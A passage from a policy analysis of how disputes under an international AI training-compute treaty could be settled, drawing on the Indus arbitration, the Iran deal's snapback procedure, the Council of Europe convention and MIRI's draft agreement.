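5. **Partial penalties.** The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose it only with some probability.

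In the measurement dispute, State A could first explain why its software was slow. The expert might then rerun several hundred stretches instead of ten. This would reduce random error, but not an error shared by every sample, such as a wrong figure for the chip's peak speed.

A pause would not help with a run that has already finished, but it could prevent another. Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from combining many small, ambiguous violations into a large one. They would be hard to justify after a single uncertain result, since State A may have done nothing wrong. Governments, rather than engineers, should decide on pauses and penalties, because both require judging how much risk and economic harm to accept.

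### Can engineers avoid deciding the law?

These proposals assume that engineers can establish the facts while someone else interprets the treaty. The counting dispute seems to allow this. An expert could calculate the size of the run under each reading of "training run":

- 1.04 × 10^26 operations if all the synthetic data counts
- 9.3 × 10^25 if only the synthetic text used in training counts, assuming State A kept three quarters of it
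- 6.2 × 10^25 if none counts

A court could then choose the reading without examining a data centre. This works well when the possible readings are known in advance. The EU has already chosen one, in the AI Act's preamble, which counts synthetic data generation towards training compute. That wording would probably also cover discarded text, since the developer generated it for the same purpose.

The separation is less clear when an activity has two purposes. If a company in State A used a chatbot to serve paying customers and later trained a new model on the chatbot's answers, an engineer could measure the operations but could not say how many belonged to the training run.

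Even the measurement dispute may really be about what the treaty's terms mean. In training, a forward pass runs data through the model, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, works out how to adjust it. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform four units of work instead of three. A run with 40% utilisation when every operation is counted would then have 30% when repeated calculations are counted only once. Both governments' figures would be right, and their disagreement would be about whether the cap includes repeated work.

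The same difficulty arose in the Indus cases. Lafitte had to interpret the treaty to judge the Baglihar dam, and he read it in light of modern engineering practice. In 2013, in a case about the Kishenganga plant, a court of arbitration took a stricter view of how far India may draw down a reservoir to flush out sediment. The current court has ruled that India must follow the treaty's design limits even where they depart from best engineering practice.

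The court has also had to rule on engineering questions. In May 2026 it decided how to calculate the largest volume of water a plant may store for generating power. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must use a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of the plant's capacity and of the demand for its electricity. The court will presume a projection acceptable if the plant supplies power at peak demand and follows actual demand across the week. An engineer still has to judge whether a particular projection is realistic, but now has a legal test to apply.

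An AI treaty could work the same way. Judges or the parties could define a training run and decide how to treat repeated operations, and an expert could apply that definition. If the definition did not cover a case, such as the chatbot's answers, the expert should report the alternative figures and refer the question back to the judges or the parties.

### The EU and UN panels

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, such as exceeding 10^25 operations. The Commission can then request documents or evaluate the model. The panel cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

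An alert like this would be useful in an AI treaty because scientists could raise a suspicion when governments were reluctant to accuse one another. But the EU panel relies on the Commission, which can compel companies to provide information. No international body could compel the United States or China in this way unless they gave it that power.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel does not cover military uses of AI.

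The UN panel can review how accurately researchers can estimate training compute, which would help negotiators choose an error margin. It has no authority to inspect a data centre, demand a company's logs or decide whether a state has broken an agreement.

### Finding neutral experts

Many of the people who best understand large training runs work for the companies that conduct them, and may own company shares. Others depend on those companies or on governments for research money and access to chips. Barring anyone with such a connection from an expert body would exclude much of the relevant expertise.

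Engineers who do not build frontier models could handle the measurement dispute, though. Those at supercomputing centres regularly measure how efficiently chips run, including for weather forecasting and physics. A treaty body could keep a list of these engineers, as Annex VIII does for its experts, and train them on AI systems before a dispute arises. The UN panel's limit of two members from any one country or institution would also be worth copying.

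Lino's case shows what independence rules can look like. In 2026 he appointed four modelling specialists to simulate water and sediment at the two plants. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) bar them from any other project involving India or Pakistan during the assignment, and from ever working on either plant afterwards. They run calculations on instructions but take no part in the decision. All four work for a French company whose chief technical officer is Lino's assistant. Pakistan accepted the independence of the three proposed first and agreed to the fourth, while India did not comment. In an AI dispute, states would find it much harder to accept four specialists from one American or Chinese AI company.

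### Protecting secrets and using intelligence

Lino gives both countries the specialists' instructions, models and underlying data, so that either can challenge the results. State A would not agree to share its training logs this way. If only the expert saw the logs and reported a single figure, State A's secrets would be safer, but State B would have to trust a result it could not check.

A computer test could reduce this problem. State B would write the test, and State A would inspect it for anything designed to steal data. The two states would then run it on a small group of chips that both had secured, and release only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues point out that a result this short cannot leak a model, whereas a few thousand characters of explanation might reveal an algorithm. In the measurement dispute, however, a "yes" would not show how close the result was to the cap. The test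 should allow a third answer, "uncertain", and report the margin of error.

Intelligence is harder to handle because the accused state also needs a chance to respond to it. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency questioned Iran about documents that appeared to describe work on nuclear weapons. The governments that had supplied the material would not let the agency give Iran copies of much of it. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not respond properly. Chalmers and Wingo note that some negotiators of the test-ban treaty wanted to exclude national intelligence from requests for inspections. The treaty allows such intelligence, but other governments may not understand or trust what they are shown.

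State B could show its satellite evidence of the hidden data centre confidentially to a few experts, which would protect the source better than showing it to a council of 41 governments. The experts would decide only whether the evidence justified an inspection, since they could not fairly find State A in breach on evidence it had never seen. But experts who understand satellite images have often worked for an intelligence service, and State A would object to some of them.

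## Deadlines, voting rules and default outcomes

After experts report, governments must decide what to do. The procedure's default outcome is what happens if they fail to agree. Under a consensus rule, as in the US-Russian commissions, the default favours the accused, who can block any conclusion. Under an automatic rule, such as the WTO's reverse consensus, it favours the accuser, who gets a result unless others act together to stop it.

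The default outcome can matter more than who sits on the deciding body. Suppose the 41 governments on the OPCW's council split 20 to 20 over an accusation, with one undecided. They cannot demand that the accused state correct the problem, because that takes 28 votes. But they also cannot stop a challenge inspection if the accuser requests one, because that takes 31.

No state has requested a challenge inspection, so the default outcome for those inspections remains untested. But governments have used the automatic default in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

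### How the Iran deal reversed the veto

Iran made the deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, and the EU also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed on Iran since 2006. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the deal attached, sets out how a participant could complain:

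1. **Joint Commission.** The participants' representatives had 15 days to resolve the complaint, or longer if they all agreed.
2. **Ministers.** Any participant could then refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days, which they could also extend by consensus.
3. **Advisory board.** Alongside the ministers or instead of them, either side could ask for the opinion of a three-member board. Each side chose one member, and the third was independent. The board had 15 days, and its opinion was not binding.
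4. **Joint Commission again.** If the complaint was still unresolved, the commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
5. **Security Council.** A complainant that was still dissatisfied, and considered the failure significant, could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Council, or do both. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.

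If the Council adopted no such resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day. The whole process took 65 days if nobody extended a stage. The complainant could still stop it during the last 30 days by telling the Council that the two sides had settled.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. According to Just Security, the negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto a resolution to restore sanctions on Iran. They therefore chose an unusual final vote, on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto by Britain, France or the United States would bring sanctions back. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls this a "reverse veto", and diplomats call the return of sanctions "snapback".

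Under the Iran nuclear deal, a participant could start the last stage of the dispute process by asserting significant non-compliance, without anyone having to establish that Iran had broken the deal (American Society of International Law, 2020).

The default was also one-sided. Iran could take a complaint about another participant to the Council, but the only sanctions that could return as a result were those on Iran. Its only useful remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement in an AI treaty, because each would want a default that could hurt the other.

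### The European complaint of 2020

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. On 14 January 2020, France, Germany and Britain referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission. Ten days later the participants agreed to extend the deadline, according to *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*, a chronology by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Iran filed its own complaint against the three European countries that July, and the participants extended that deadline too. The European complaint was still unresolved in October 2023.

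Emmott (2020), in *Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N.*, reported that the EU wanted to avoid a strict time limit that would force the dispute over Iran's nuclear program to the Security Council. The default outcome there, renewed sanctions, would probably have ended the deal, because Iran had said it would treat them as grounds to stop complying. A default this severe can discourage the accuser from triggering it.

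Waiting also allowed Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to grow from nearly 12 times the permitted amount in November 2020 to more than 40 times by May 2025.

### The American attempt of 2020

On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only the Dominican Republic supported the request. Six days later the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, a step that would bring back all the old sanctions, including the embargo.

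Only a "participant" in the deal could give this notice, and the United States had left more than two years earlier. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* describes the dispute over whether it still qualified. The United States pointed out that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant, and the deal had no procedure for withdrawing. Its opponents could cite President Trump's 2018 order, which had a passage headed "Ending United States Participation".

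Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote to object, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it could take no further action without consensus, so the Council never voted on continuing the relief. The United States held that sanctions therefore returned automatically on 19 September, while the objecting members held that nobody had given valid notice and the 30 days had never begun. CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited "uncertainty" and declined to act. The United States withdrew its notice in February 2021, after Joe Biden became president.

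The opponents had the more natural reading, since a state that has publicly left an agreement is not usually a participant in it. But the resolution did not appoint anyone to decide who could start the process. An AI treaty with an automatic default should also name someone, perhaps the president of a court, to rule within a few days on whether a notice is valid.

### The European notice of 2025

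Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the power to restore the old sanctions on Iran. By default, the sanctions would return if a participant complained in time, and Iran would be permanently free of them if none did.

In a letter of 8 August 2025 (*Iran nuclear*), the French, German and British foreign ministers (the E3) offered Iran an extension if it resumed negotiations and addressed their main concerns. Iran did not take up the offer, and on 28 August the E3 notified the Security Council.

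The deadline led Iran to agree with the International Atomic Energy Agency on 9 September on how inspections might resume. But the agreement set no dates for Iran to act, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025).

South Korea, as the Council's president, submitted the required draft to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September, four members voted for the draft, nine voted against it and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 for six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

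The draft resolution to continue Iran's relief from UN sanctions fell five votes short, so Britain and France did not need to veto it. The outcome still depended on the Security Council voting on whether to continue relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. Nine members opposed further relief, and nine votes are enough to impose sanctions if no permanent member objects. But Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to impose them, leaving Iran without UN sanctions.

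Russia told the Council that there "has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In a joint *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), China, Iran and Russia argued that the Europeans had no standing because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not exhausted the dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in 2020 and pursued it for far longer than required.

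The Europeans have the better case. The resolution requires only a notice from a participant, and they had never left the deal. In October 2023 they kept some sanctions that they had promised to lift, but the deal allowed a dissatisfied complainant to stop performing its commitments. Also, if only blameless states could complain, almost any accused state could block the process with a counter-accusation.

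### Sanctions without monitors

The dispute over whether sanctions on Iran had returned continued in 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that in June Russia and China opposed holding a meeting about the committee that oversees the sanctions. Whether to hold the meeting was a procedural question, so they could not veto it, and they lost by 11 votes to two.

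The return of sanctions had also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the Council never approved the members Guterres proposed. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to renew the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted in favour, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The Council's failure to agree had therefore restored the sanctions but ended the monitoring. A treaty that imposes penalties automatically should also renew its monitors' mandate automatically.

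The sanctions also did not bring Iran back into compliance. Inspectors still could not verify its enriched uranium a year later, although American and Israeli attacks on Iran make it impossible to isolate the sanctions' effect.

### Six procedures compared

The table has two rows for the OPCW's council because its default outcome depends on the question it is deciding. The times for the court and the trade panel are the estimates for the counting dispute.

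| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can block it | Time to a result | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Either state, if both have consented | A state that has not consented | Four to seven years | The activity continues, unless the judges make an interim order |
| WTO-style panel | Any member | Nobody alone, if the appeal body has members | 15 months officially, about 20 in practice | The ruling takes effect |
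| US-Russian commission | Either government | Either government | No limit | Nothing changes |
| OPCW council: challenge inspection | Any party | 31 of 41 members | Up to five days until inspectors enter, with minimum notice | The inspection goes ahead |
| OPCW council: demand for action | Any party can raise a concern | Any 14 members | No fixed limit | No demand |
| Montreal committee | Any party, the secretariat or the party itself | The parties, if they do not adopt its advice | Often six months to a year or more | The party keeps its privileges |
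| Iran deal | Any participant | Nine Security Council members, if no permanent member vetoes | 65 days without extensions | UN sanctions return |

State A's run in the measurement dispute lasted 100 days. State A could complete at least 14 runs of that length before the Court ruled, and about six before a panel's ruling became final at the WTO's usual pace.

Even the Iran deal's 65-day procedure would be slow. If State A's chips achieve 40% utilisation, the run crosses the cap after about 96 days. For the procedure to finish by then, State B would have to complain within the first 31 days, when it might not yet know about the run. Sanctions that began on day 96 would not stop the chips from running either.

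### The case for and against very short deadlines

Short deadlines are attractive because a completed training run is hard to undo. They also remove the accused party's incentive to stall. One draft AI treaty sets time limits of 36 hours and five days.

A quick judgment is more likely to be wrong, and if violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose inspectors apply a fast test to 200 large training runs, two of which break the cap. If the test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of lawful runs, it will flag about ten lawful runs and two violations on average.

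correct alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

About five alarms in six would be false. If a slower test wrongly flagged only 0.5% of lawful runs, the number of false alarms would fall to about one.

Short deadlines can also make a confrontation worse. A government that has only 36 hours to answer an accusation may not have time to find out what one of its companies has been doing, and its rivals may take its silence as a sign of guilt.

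The treaty can avoid much of this conflict by separating pausing a run from ruling on a breach. A temporary pause can start quickly on limited evidence, while the ruling and any penalty come after the experts finish their review.

### Pausing the disputed run

Pausing training is technically easy, and the main loss is time, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one.

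The pause need not begin on the day of the complaint. Suppose the experts agree that State A's chips could not possibly exceed 50% utilisation. The run then cannot reach the cap before

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.50) = 6.67 million seconds, or about 77 days.

If State B complains on day 40, the experts have 37 days to examine the records while the run continues. The run pauses on day 77 unless they have cleared it by then. State A would have a strong reason to cooperate, because hiding its logs would lead to the pause.

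This works only if inspectors know how many chips are involved and when the run began. They wouldn't know either of these things for the hidden data centre, so the treaty should require State A to switch off the chips there as soon as it receives notice of an inspection. State A could hardly object to the lost time, because it had no right to operate undeclared chips.

Once a training run has finished, as in the measurement dispute, an interim order could forbid State A from releasing the model or deleting its training logs. Inspectors could seal a copy of the logs on site, but they could not rule out secret use of the model.

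The counting dispute calls for a default interpretation of the treaty. Under a consensus rule, State A can keep leaving synthetic data out of its total for as long as the talks last. If the treaty instead required states to count disputed operations until the parties or a court decided otherwise, State A would be the party with a reason to seek a quick ruling.

The treaty must also settle how a pause ends. Under the OPCW's voting rule, if a pause continued until 28 of 41 governments voted to lift it, any 14 could keep State A's chips idle indefinitely. If it lapsed unless 28 voted to extend it, any 14 could let State A restart its chips. American federal courts deal with a similar problem by changing the default over time. An emergency order that a judge issues without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days, and the applicant must justify a longer one at a hearing. An AI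 treaty could allow one automatic pause of 14 days and require a vote for anything longer.

Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring technology that can also enforce the rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. A pause that starts on the basis of one government's claim alone would go against that advice. Requiring the expert body to confirm that the evidence is serious would be a reasonable safeguard, provided the body had to answer within a day or two.

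### Who pays if the complaint fails

A mistaken pause would be expensive. If an hour's work by one chip is worth $2, stopping State A's run for 14 days costs

30,000 chips × 336 hours × $2 = about $20 million.

Resolution 2231 did not provide for making an unsuccessful complainant pay, and the OPCW's council can make an accuser pay only if its request was abusive. By contrast, American courts usually require a private applicant for an emergency order to put up money in advance, which compensates the other side if the order proves unjustified.

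Making every unsuccessful accuser pay would deter poorer countries from making accusations, including some with sincere and reasonable suspicions. It would barely deter the United States or China, because delaying a rival's best model by two weeks could be worth far more than $20 million. A treaty fund could cover the loss when the accuser has no large AI programme and acted in good faith.

The treaty could instead require an accuser that is itself a leading AI power to stop the same number of its own chips for the same period. State B would then gain no lead from a false accusation, but might still accept losing two weeks if it truly feared the model. State B could evade the rule by asking an ally with few chips to complain on its behalf, so the treaty should allow only one automatic pause per training run, whoever asks for it.

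## Dispute clauses in existing and draft AI agreements

The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, gives no court, council or expert the power to decide a dispute. Researchers have drafted stricter agreements, and the most detailed would give that power to the United States and China.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 29 of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) lets states in a dispute choose how to settle it, but names one option, the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of all the convention's parties. The conference can help the two states reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the convention, but neither state has to follow its advice. It will adopt its rules of procedure after the convention takes effect, so we do not yet know whether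 an accused state could block a recommendation.

The convention sets no penalty for a breach. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also give independent domestic bodies the power to oversee compliance, so a government would probably feel more pressure from its own regulators than from other parties.

Most disputes about training limits would fall outside the convention. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even a civilian training run would therefore usually fall outside it until the developer released the model.

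Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A dispute about a company would have to start with what that company's government had promised. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness.

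The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in late October that only the European Union had ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if enough other states ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. The United States has signed it, but China has not.

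### Article XI of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much stricter draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, restricts some research, and requires monitoring of all but the smallest groups of AI chips.

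Article XI sets out what happens when one party doubts another:

1. The first party notifies the other of its concern, which can be a suspected breach or just an ambiguous situation. It also informs the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body.
2. The other party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the issue, the first party can ask the council to help adjudicate it. The council shares relevant information, and can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.
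4. If the council finds a violation, it can respond.

The council could require more monitoring or restrictions, make a party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XII lets a single party carry them out as a last resort without the council's prior approval.

A party could not quickly escape a finding by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. But a government determined to leave might ignore that duty too.

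Only the first exchange has deadlines. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting, but Article XI does not limit how long the council can take. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of the draft's numbers as best guesses.

### Changes from the Chemical Weapons Convention

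The drafters based Article XI on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They halved the time for answering a question to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. They changed the voting rules much more than the deadlines.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | 10 days | Five days |
| Members of the council | 41 elected governments | The United States and China at first |
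| Votes for an important decision | 28 | All members |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 members object | Needs every member's approval |
| Access to the site | Up to five days after the minimum notice | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |

The draft's council would also be more powerful than the OPCW's. It could order a party to give up hardware, whereas the OPCW's council has to recommend to the Conference of all the parties that it suspend a party's rights. The MIRI draft has no such conference to decide cases. Other parties could attend a review conference every three years, but a state that failed to persuade the council could not appeal to those parties.

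Article XI does not mention the International Court of Justice. In their commentary, just after describing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters write that parties "are also encouraged to refer cases" to the Court. It is unclear whether they mean the parties to that convention or to their own agreement. In either case, encouragement would not give the Court jurisdiction, which requires consent. States that wanted judges to interpret the agreement would have to add a clause giving them jurisdiction.

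### A council of two

Under Article III, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. A proposal fails if the members do not reach consensus. Each member can also veto decisions by the technical body.

MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". That is plausible when neither the United States nor China has a stake in a dispute. But if one accused the other, the council would consist of the accuser and the accused, and would work much like a US-Soviet consultative commission.

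The consensus rule is most damaging for challenge inspections. Article X requires the council to approve each one by consensus, and nothing in Articles III, X or XI stops an accused member from voting. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's.

A lawyer might argue that findings of violation do not require consensus. Article III requires it only for "proactive" decisions, a word the draft does not define, and a ruling on a complaint could be called reactive. The argument would not work for inspections, because Article X expressly requires consensus for those.

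Scher and colleagues give the two governments this much control because they consider both essential to any agreement and expect each to insist on checking the other for itself. Their draft therefore requires the technical body to share everything it receives, unfiltered, with both governments, and each would combine this with its own intelligence. A government that blocked the inspection of a building would also look guilty, although its refusal would not reveal how many chips were inside.

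Barring an accused member from voting would not work in a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. Admitting more members would create more vetoes unless the voting rule also changed.

A quota of automatic inspections would be better. New START let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year without needing the other's approval for each one. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If the United States and China were each entitled to some of those inspections, neither could block them, and the limit would still protect both from constant inspections. Both countries might resist, since New START inspectors visited declared bases, while a challenge inspection could take inspectors into an undeclared building.

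Even then, the accused state could obstruct the choice of inspectors, because it and the accuser must both approve the team. Under the draft, the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if governments agreed on the names before a dispute arose.

### The measurement dispute under the draft

The draft caps training runs at 10^24, a hundredth of the cap in the four test disputes. State A's run would be 78 times the draft's limit by its own figures and 104 times by State B's, so both states would agree that it was over the limit. The same dispute could still arise over a run on 300 chips instead of 30,000. To test the procedure, suppose that the parties keep the cap at 10^26 but adopt the rest of the draft, and that State A and State B are the council's two members.

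The measurement dispute would then probably start before the training. State A would have to report the run in advance, with its code, data and an estimate of the operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. State B's inspector could refuse unless State A shortened the run or showed that its chips would achieve only 30% utilisation.

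If the inspectors disagreed, State A could not lawfully start the run. Disagreement therefore favours the objector when a run is declared, but favours the accused when someone requests an inspection of a hidden site. State B could abuse its power to refuse, but State A could retaliate by withholding approval from State B's runs, which gives both governments a reason to compromise.

The draft's definition might also settle part of the dispute. It measures training by the number of mathematical operations "done", which suggests that repeated calculations count. If State A reached 30% only by leaving those out, State B would have the better reading.

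State B would have much less influence once training had begun. The technical body can pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, but State A could veto the pause. Both governments would have the monitoring data, so their engineers might still agree on the true figure, though State A would expose a good deal about its training methods in the process. If the figure were above the cap, the council could find a violation only with State A's vote.

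### The counting dispute under the draft

The draft defines a training run as a computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Generating text does not optimize parameters, so the definition favours State A. State A could add that the drafters list "data generation" elsewhere among the methods used to create frontier models, but omit it from their definition of a training run.

State B's best reply is that the definition covers reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model may learn from output it has just produced. Generating that output is arguably part of training. This argument would be good for text generated during training, but weaker for a dataset that another model generated beforehand.

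Under Article XI, State B would receive State A's explanation within five days, but the explanation would probably just repeat State A's interpretation. The technical body could propose a clearer definition, but State A could veto it. The body's head could also lower the training cap immediately if delay posed a security risk. That change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, while a training run like State A's lasts 100 days.

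The draft handles questions about restricted research better. A division of the technical body, with a representative from every party, answers questions from governments, companies and researchers about what they may study. The same division could also answer questions about what counts as training, so a developer could find out whether synthetic data counted before spending money on a run. State A could still veto an answer it disliked, unless the treaty made the answer binding until the council agreed to change it.

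### The late declaration under the draft

If State C missed the deadline for its chip inventory because it lacked the staff, another party could send it a notice. State C would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain the delay. It should be able to do both easily, but neither would complete the inventory.

The responses listed in Article XI would give State C little help. Extra monitoring could reassure other governments while they waited, but taking away State C's chips or imposing sanctions would not help it count them. The list is not exhaustive, so the council could agree to a timetable and ask other governments for specialists, but it would have to improvise, as the OPCW's members did over the missed destruction deadlines.

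Article XI is also written for cases where one party raises a concern about another. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it has no separate route for a government to report its own failure and ask for help. A facilitative committee would provide this route without changing the rest of the draft.

### The hidden data centre under the draft

To avoid warning State A, State B could skip the Article XI notice and ask the council directly for a challenge inspection under Article X. But State A sits on the council, so it would learn of the request anyway. State A could then vote against the inspection and move the chips.

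Against a country outside the council, the procedure could work well and is a clear improvement on the chemical weapons procedure. If the United States and China both approved the inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials who had reached the site could inspect vehicles leaving it.

Speed would matter even more at the draft's own cap. A hall of 5,000 chips running at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 operations in

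10^24 ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

The five days allowed for an explanation would use up most of that time. By contrast, a group of 16 chips, about the largest the draft would leave unmonitored, would take around five years to reach the same total.

Whistleblowers could also expose the hall. The draft protects them from retaliation, gives them confidential ways to report violations, and requires parties to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. An engineer could therefore provide evidence without the council's permission. That evidence might convince other governments that State A was cheating, but inspectors still could not enter the building if State A kept voting against inspection.

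### Other draft agreements

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow developers to train models above a compute threshold, subject to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it considered the risks unacceptable.

This would make the measurement and counting disputes less serious, because State A would need an audit for a run above the threshold instead of having to abandon it. But governments would then have to argue about whether a risk is acceptable. That is harder to settle than the amount of training compute, which engineers can measure at least roughly, because it requires a judgment about how much danger to tolerate. AI safety institutes are usually government bodies, so an American and a Chinese institute might disagree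 for political reasons as well as scientific ones. The network would need a rule for what happens to the model while they disagree.

An earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, from 2023, proposes a global cap on training compute and negotiations to create an international agency to enforce it. This would let governments agree on a cap quickly, but State B would have no agency to examine its complaint until the negotiations succeeded. State A might also negotiate slowly if it expected to be the first government accused.

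### AI agents that follow treaties

A different approach is to prevent breaches by building treaty obligations into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, discusses how states might use such agents for intelligence analysis, military decisions and industrial planning. A treaty-following agent would refuse an instruction that would make its government break the treaty. For example, an agent managing State A's data centres could decline to start a training run above the cap.

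Each state's AI agent would need an interpretation of the treaty before it could obey it. If each government supplied its own, the dispute over whether to count synthetic data would remain. State A's agent would leave it out, State B's would include it, and both could truthfully report that they were following the treaty. If the agents interpreted the text themselves, their answers might depend on how a company had trained them, and neither government would have much reason to accept the other's agent as a judge.

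The parties could instead have a court or a joint legal body interpret the treaty, and require every agent to use its interpretations. An agent facing a question that body had not yet considered could stop and ask for advice before acting, which would avoid a dispute that might otherwise arise after the run. The body would have to answer quickly, or governments would be tempted to override their agents.

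Inspectors would also have to check that the approved agent was controlling the chips and that nobody had changed its instructions. That might be possible in a declared data centre, but in the hidden hall State A could use software that had never been trained on the treaty.
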